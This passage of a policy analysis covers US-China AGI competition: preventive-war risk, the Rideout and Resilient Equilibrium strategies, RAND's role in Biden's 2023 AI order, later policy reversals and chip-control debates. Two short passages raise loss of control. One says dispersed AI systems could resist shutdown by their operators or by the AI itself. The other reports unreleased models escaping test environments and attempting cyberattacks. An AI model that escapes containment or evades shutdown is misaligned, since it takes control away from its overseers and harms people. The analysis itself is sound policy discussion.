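Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that the odds of preventive war are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first-mover advantage to last.

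A plausible reason for the difference is that, before anyone has AGI, an attacker would risk a war with an equally strong opponent over a project that might fail. A country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might be better able to attack without heavy losses. The finding should worry anyone who thinks a large American lead would improve safety. If the United States reached AGI first, the most likely preventive attack might be an American attack on a Chinese project that was catching up.

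These judgments concern an event with no close precedent, and even the better historical comparisons are imperfect. Leaders who considered attacking a nuclear program could look for reactors and enrichment plants, but AI progress is much harder to observe, and an attack on data centers might not destroy the knowledge needed to rebuild.

Mueller's chapter describes three approaches to preventing an attack. A country can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive through transparency or shared technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations because the victim may not know whom to punish, while protection does not depend on identifying the attacker.

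### The AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy built mainly around protection. They argue that an all-out race to AGI would seriously endanger the United States, and they attribute that race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

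According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique of the paper, supporters of racing have to assume that the United States will arrive first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not attack, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

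The strategy is modeled on Cold War nuclear planning. In the early 1950s, many American bombers would have depended on a few bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND warned about this weakness, and the United States later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. A country that could survive an attack and still retaliate had less need to fire first in a crisis, and its enemy had less to gain by attacking.

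Frelinger and Mueller want similar security for the transition to AGI. They would make the American AI ecosystem resilient enough that an attacker could not easily disable it, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons before those weapons encourage aggression. The anonymous critique lists hardening, backup capacity and dispersal among the measures. It also describes two proposed institutions, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office coordinating.

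Frelinger and Mueller's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster and leave future leaders with as many choices as possible. Officials who expect AGI in two years and those who expect it in twenty could therefore support the same program. The strategy is meant to work whoever is ahead, so they do not try to win the race. They do not try to slow it either, because they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

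In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, good countermeasures would make coming second less harmful and so weaken the reason to accelerate. But American countermeasures do this only for the United States. China would still fear coming second unless it could also withstand the arrival of an American AGI. Nuclear deterrence was stable in the Cold War because both sides had secure weapons. Applied to both countries, the analogy suggests that Washington should want China to have some of the same resilience, which would be hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping China as far behind as possible.

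The analogy is weakest on what survives an attack. A submarine with nuclear missiles can devastate an enemy even if its own side has fewer weapons. A data center that survives sabotage still has only its existing AI, which might be of little use against a much better system. The anonymous critique focuses on this problem. If AGI can repeatedly improve itself, a country could protect everything it has and still fall hopelessly behind. Fearon's argument is a partial answer, because a country that kept its nuclear deterrent would not be helpless, though it could still lose its economic position and much of its influence.

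The *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises other practical difficulties. The proposed intelligence center would have to spot dangerous military uses of AI early, but Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI. A new weapon may leave more evidence than a better model, but detecting either depends on finding out what secretive developers are doing. The report also questions the claim that Rideout would be relatively cheap, given the cost of hardening so much infrastructure, and warns that Beijing might see defensive measures as preparation for a confrontation.

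Protecting AI systems from foreign attack could also conflict with preventing loss of control. A widely dispersed AI system with several backups is harder for an attacker to destroy, and potentially harder for its operators to stop if it misbehaves. A resilient system would need shutdown controls that its owners could use but an attacker or the AI itself could not.

### Resilience with promises of restraint

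In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", a strategy much like Rideout. Both depend mainly on resilience, but Mazarr adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries could also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

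Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly. People would need time to validate even a brilliant system's scientific discoveries and to manufacture new products, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate every field at once. He is more worried about a series of smaller emergencies caused by misuse or loss of control, which a government cannot prevent by threatening another government's data centers.

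He therefore rejects mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which relies on threats of sabotage. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman had earlier argued that there would be no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war. Constant readiness to strike could create a "hair-trigger balance". Mazarr adds that MAIM's supporters misunderstand the Cold War precedent, because nuclear deterrence came from the ability to retaliate after an attack and did not require either side to keep threatening a first strike.

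Supporters of MAIM reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and that military cyber units have reason to prepare attacks on data centers anyway. They also argue that other countries could consider a bid for superintelligent dominance an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. The first point is fair, since governments will probably prepare for sabotage whatever RAND recommends. The second supports Mazarr's worry as much as it rebuts it, because two governments that both believe they are acting in self-defense can easily end up at war.

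The promises are the least secure part of Mazarr's plan. Neither country could be sure that the other would keep its word in a crisis, and Mazarr himself says there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. The aim of not falling decisively behind could also restart the race. If neither government knows exactly how far ahead the other is, each will want a margin of safety, which will alarm the other.

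### Whether an American lead reduces the danger

Most of these authors were not asking directly whether a US lead reduces catastrophic risk. The answers in the table follow from their arguments.

| Work | Effect of a US lead on catastrophic risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chase and Marcellino | Could raise it | Conflict may become more likely if either country achieves AGI |
| *Contingency Frameworks* | Leaves the question open | Cooperation could become useful whoever is ahead |
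| Vaynman and Volpe | Matters little | Rivals need to be able to recognize military AI |
| Ding | Matters little | Reaching AGI first is less important than adopting AI widely |
| Kahl and Mitre | Matters little by itself | Avoiding disaster is separate from reaching AGI first |
| Jackson | Matters little by itself | A leader can still suffer costly accidents |
| Kreps | Matters little by itself | The length of the uncertain period is more important |
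| Brundage | Raises it if the leader cuts corners | Competition weakens safety and security |
| Fearon | Matters little for nuclear war | Deterrence survives, while dangerous weapons may spread |
| Burdette and Demelash | Can raise it | A monopoly gives its owner a reason to attack |
| Frelinger and Mueller | An all-out attempt to gain one raises it | Rivals may race, escalate or attack |
| Mazarr | Staying level reduces it, while dominance could raise it | A country that is not far behind has less reason to panic |

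None of these writers argues that a large lead would make the world safer by itself. Mazarr comes closest, but he wants the United States to avoid a serious disadvantage, which it could do while roughly level with China. Their arguments rely little on the idea that the country should get far ahead so that it has time to be careful. Some of the writers would still support chip controls for economic or military reasons.

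The disagreement over the word "race" is mostly about how quickly AGI would arrive and how long the winner's advantage would last. People who expect an abrupt and permanent advantage will think that the marathon comparison suggests too slow a pace and that resilience is too weak a defense, while people who expect gradual change will think that a sprint adds danger for little gain. No experiment can settle this before governments have to act, but evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development and how quickly followers reproduce new abilities could narrow the range of reasonable views.

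Several RAND authors have looked for policies that do not depend on a particular forecast for AI. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) urges officials to prepare for an AI-driven crisis whether or not they expect much from the technology. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Mazarr and Anca Agachi compare six model strategies and identify "no-regret" first steps. These approaches are useful for preparations that nearly everyone can support, such as emergency planning, but Chorev and Predd also tell officials to expect policy trade-offs.

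Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way to coexist with AI systems while people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security architecture stable enough to give countries time to develop it. Each depends on the other. A government that focused only on competition could undermine the stability it needs for safety, but if it ignored competition, it might find that its rivals had no interest in stability. People who prioritize competition and people who prioritize safety could both accept this and still disagree about how long to delay a powerful model for testing if China seemed three months behind.

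## What became of the recommendations in US policy

Between October 2022 and December 2026, the US government tried some version of every main policy that RAND authors had recommended or studied: controls on AI chips, reporting of large training runs, customer screening by cloud providers, protection of model weights, testing of models before release, and talks with China. Most of these measures changed or ended after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president in January 2025, and some later returned in narrower form.

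### Chip controls and the 2023 executive order

The Commerce Department issued the first chip controls on October 7, 2022. They required licenses to sell advanced AI chips and many chipmaking tools to China, which the department said was using such technology for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The department therefore justified the controls mainly as a response to a rival state, with little reference to accidents or terrorists.

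Matheny had been at RAND for only three months by then. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that while he worked in the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from Georgetown, to help with AI policy. The news outlet Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Matheny's connection to the controls therefore dates from his time in government. When he asked senators for strong export controls in April 2023, he was supporting an existing policy.

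On October 30, 2023, Biden signed a much broader measure, the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Developers also had to report who held a model's weights and how they protected them. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* connected this requirement with the laboratories' growing worry about theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and American cloud companies had to report on certain foreign customers.

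According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies completed every action due in the order's first year on time, more than 100 in all. But many of those actions were plans, guidelines or proposals. The Commerce Department proposed permanent rules on reporting and on cloud customers but had finished neither when Biden left office.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. In a replacement order signed three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to write a new action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

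### RAND's part in the order

In a letter to Matheny published in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. Cruz was making a partisan case and asking for documents, so the letter contains allegations and no findings, but it does collect the main public evidence. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House with the draft. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules.

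Even by the spokesperson's modest account, RAND had some influence. Cruz went further and wrote that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Jeff Alstott, who testified six weeks before the order. The table compares his proposals to a Senate subcommittee, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), with the order Biden signed.

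| Alstott's proposal | Closest provision in the order |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Reports on clusters above a higher threshold, and on foreign cloud customers who train powerful models |
| Require developers to protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on how developers protect models above the same threshold |
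| Independent assessments before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Reports on the results of developers' safety tests, with no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbor in which companies can share safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Customer checks by suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it | Screening standards that apply through federal research funding |
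| Screening of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences | The same standards |

Cruz overstated how closely the order matched Alstott's proposals. It covered most of the same subjects but usually required less, and it often required only reporting on measures that Alstott had wanted to make mandatory. Its threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or around 100,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That was ten times as many chips as Alstott had proposed and a hundred times as many as Matheny had.

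Policy can also resemble RAND's recommendations because officials already held similar views. In July 2023, before Alstott testified, seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. Trump had ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers even earlier, in January 2021, using emergency powers against cyberattacks. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, Biden presented his own cloud rules as an extension of those powers. Alstott had himself come from Biden's White House, so he and the officials writing Biden's order may have reached the same views together before he joined RAND.

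The compute threshold is better evidence of influence, because two people are less likely to arrive independently at the same specific number than at the same general idea. Matheny suggested 10²⁶ operations in June 2023, Alstott repeated it in September, and Biden adopted it in October. Together with Politico's report about drafts, this makes it likely that RAND staff shaped the technical design of the reporting rules. There is much weaker evidence that they persuaded the White House to regulate AI in the first place.

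Cruz also suspected a financial motive, pointing to Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND and Matheny's role as a trustee of a trust overseeing Anthropic. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, after Biden signed the order. Cruz argued that the order would protect powerful, established companies. This is hard to accept because only the largest developers would have exceeded the reporting threshold, so smaller competitors would have had nothing to report.

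### Reversals from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Framework, which rationed AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before most companies had to comply. The withdrawal also ended the licensing rule for unpublished model weights. Trump had already revoked the order that required reports on weight security, so both of the Biden administration's main measures on weights were gone by that summer.

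The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. Transformer emphasizes the parts about removing regulation, building data centers and spreading American technology abroad. In the plan, the White House also told agencies to test leading models for national security risks, fund research on how to control AI systems, and explore chips that can verify their own location. It wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. RAND authors had recommended or studied each of these measures, and someone worried only about catastrophe could support most of them.

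Chip policy changed direction several times. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That month, Congress was finishing a defense bill from which Nvidia, with White House support, had succeeded in removing new chip restrictions, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

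Defenders of these sales also talked about beating China. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world running on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, a government has less reason to deny a rival chips and more reason to keep it as a customer. The goal of beating China can therefore justify either banning or allowing chip sales, depending on what one thinks the competition is about.

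Officials tightened the rules again in November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the new rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. From November 19, a data center outside China needed a license for advanced American chips if it supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, adds that the rule requires licenses for five more countries with a high risk of smuggling and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The rule has a similar purpose to the customer screening that Matheny recommended in 2023, but Rhodium attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council and does not suggest that RAND was involved.

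Congress was meanwhile preparing to put three restrictions into law. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, and on December 3, 2026, they got the last committee chairman's approval they needed. Faisal describes the restrictions.

| Bill | Main effect if it becomes law |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access to advanced chips, and gives Congress 30 days to block other licenses |
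| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, after 150 days in which partner countries can align their own rules |

The Chip Security Act would require a version of the hardware mechanisms RAND has studied, but only to determine where chips go, not to distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones.

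### Which measures lasted

The table shows which concern each measure mainly served, judging by the measure's contents and officials' stated reasons, and its status as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Competition | Still in force, after both loosening and tightening |
| Reports on training runs and clusters, October 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Ended in January 2025 |
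| Reports on the security of model weights, October 2023 | Both | Ended in January 2025 |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers, October 2023 | Both | Ended in January 2025; narrower limits on Chinese customers began in November 2026 |
| Government testing of leading models, from 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Continues under a renamed institute |
| Official talks with China on AI, May 2024 | Catastrophic risk | AI returned to the two leaders' agenda in 2026 |
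| Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Mainly competition | Ended in May 2025 |
| Early government access to new models, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk | In force, but voluntary |

Concern about competition with China underlies both the longest-lasting restriction and the shortest-lived, the Diffusion Framework. Biden's 2023 executive order, much of which rested on fear of catastrophe, lasted almost 15 months, more than three times as long as the framework. Measures to protect model weights fared no better than the rest, even though either concern would be enough to justify them.

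Differences in whom the measures burdened explain the pattern somewhat better. The 2022 controls mainly affected Chinese buyers and a few suppliers. The Diffusion Framework restricted most countries and American cloud companies, and the reporting rules applied to American developers. Party politics also mattered, since Trump was ending his predecessor's policies and a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Eight measures, several of which ended on the same day, are too few to separate these causes.

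The measures against catastrophe that survived are voluntary for companies. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to test frontier models before release. *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, describes this testing as the center's responsibility. Data & Society welcomed government oversight but warned against relying on laboratory tests of a few models.

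The order that followed was weaker than its drafts. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign it in May. The version he signed in June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Alstott had wanted independent reviewers who could hold back an unsafe model. Under the order, a developer can refuse access, or grant it and release the model 30 days later whatever the testers find.

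### Whether talk of a race crowded out caution

Transformer argues that technology companies and their allies have used the race with China to make caution look like surrender. Its examples include a 2024 warning, on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group with funding from Meta made a similar argument against state AI laws. OpenAI's suggestions to the White House for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the rivalry, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

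These examples prove that people used the argument, but it is harder to show that it determined any outcome. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

A new Republican president would probably have revoked Biden's order even without any talk of a race with China. Transformer quotes Sacks saying that DeepSeek's new model proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But DeepSeek released that model on the day of the repeal, and the Republican Party had promised to revoke the order six months earlier. Cruz's letter from September 2024 better shows what the order's opponents disliked.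 He objected that it would let officials control speech, monitor companies and favor large developers, and he did not base his case on China.

The best support for Transformer's charge comes from official policy after the repeal. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". He also directed the Justice Department in the order to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump thus gave competitive advantage as a reason for attacking regulation at a time when states were writing much of the American law on AI safety.

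The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a related charge, that American policy has blocked progress on international AI safety rules. AI safety researchers had first proposed controlling computing power to keep anyone from misusing AI. The essay argues that by 2022 policymakers had turned the idea almost entirely against China, although no worldwide safety rules can work without China's participation. This account fits the chip controls well, but the claim that American policy has blocked progress is too strong. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025, China introduced its new AI safety institute at a closed meeting in Paris, which the essay's author attended.

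The counterargument is that rivalry with China persuaded policymakers to consider measures that safety arguments alone could not have advanced. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted in Transformer, said "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She meant this as a criticism, but supporters of chip tracking or model testing could use the same tactic to advance those measures.

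Defenders of the AI Safety Institute seem to have followed that advice when the institute faced large staff cuts in early 2025. Fortune (2025) printed a safety advocate's warning about the loss of expertise under the heading "A gift to China". In May, the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Secretary to expand the institute's work. The institute survived, and this support was useful because the administration had just repealed the order that gave the institute many of its duties.

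In *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed that the institute assess Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent Chinese theft, and prepare for developments in the competition. None of these tasks was to find out whether an American model might escape its developer's control. Although the rivalry did not persuade these lawmakers to ask for safety testing, it may have preserved an ability that the government later needed for safety, because an institute can use the same staff and equipment for both jobs.

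Rivalry with China was not always needed to justify action on AI risk. The June 2026 order is weak, but an administration hostile to AI regulation adopted it without using China as the main argument. Washington Technology attributes the order to growing fear of catastrophic cyberattacks with AI, which the administration was trying to reconcile with its support for innovation. Officials had more reason for concern by then than in 2023, because models had become much better at hacking.

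The record supports a limited version of Transformer's charge. Talk of a race gave opponents of regulation a respectable argument and helped them attack state laws, but they had other arguments and would probably have won some of the same fights without it. The reply is right about chip controls and partly right about the institute. It is weak on the reporting rules, which were lost even though their supporters also promised American leadership.

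### Chip access and the 2026 debate on pacing

In September 2026, after unreleased models had broken out of closed test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The main objection, which Senator Rounds had put to Mitre in 2025, was that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not. Brookings released a podcast that month titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

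Rhodium Group explains why people who want to slow AI development now often support chip controls. Their argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If this process could soon run without people, the first country to start it might gain a decisive lead, but the process might also be dangerous enough to justify limiting its speed. The United States could then limit its own laboratories without falling behind only if something also held China back. Rhodium associates this argument, a version of the case for staying ahead in order to be careful, with Anthropic and many people who favor a hard line on China.

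Huang and others reply that AI progress will stay gradual and that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips. Rhodium estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under a transactional policy and under a strict one. The transactional policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies, while the strict policy ends sales of the H200 and enforces the rules against smuggling and remote access.

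| US policy | Advantage in 2027 | Advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict controls leave a larger gap in every case. But if Huang is right that controls speed up Chinese production and sales slow it down, the relevant comparison is between strict controls with fast Chinese growth and a transactional policy with slow growth. Both give the US a fivefold advantage in 2030, though the strict policy gives it a much larger lead in 2027. Someone who wants to use that lead for testing would therefore have to start soon, and could not count on chip controls to protect a slowdown into the next decade.

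Controls that only hold China back also give it no reason to slow down voluntarily. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development unless it agrees to a deal in which both countries slow down. They would trade controls for Chinese restraint, unlike Rhodium's hard-liners, who want controls whatever China does.

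The older "entente strategy" also combined pressure with an offer. Transformer notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited it to a RAND draft in a 2024 essay. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would advance quickly in AI, limit their rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that accepted their terms. But those terms included becoming a democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party would presumably regard as surrender. A mutual limit on AI development would require much less of the Party, so it has a better chance of acceptance.

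Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is rational in a single decision only if the added risk of catastrophe outweighs the value of a head start and each government trusts the other enough. Threatening to cut off chips could help by making it harder for China to get a head start, but it would not reassure China that the United States will also slow down.

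The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The Commerce Department then issued its November chip rule days before Trump left to see Xi in Shenzhen. The timing could have strengthened Trump's position or confirmed Chinese suspicions that Washington mainly wants to stay ahead. Beijing had already denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

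Those bills would make an American threat more credible. They would also make a trade harder to arrange, because while the ban lasted, Trump could not offer China Blackwell-class chips in exchange for slowing down.
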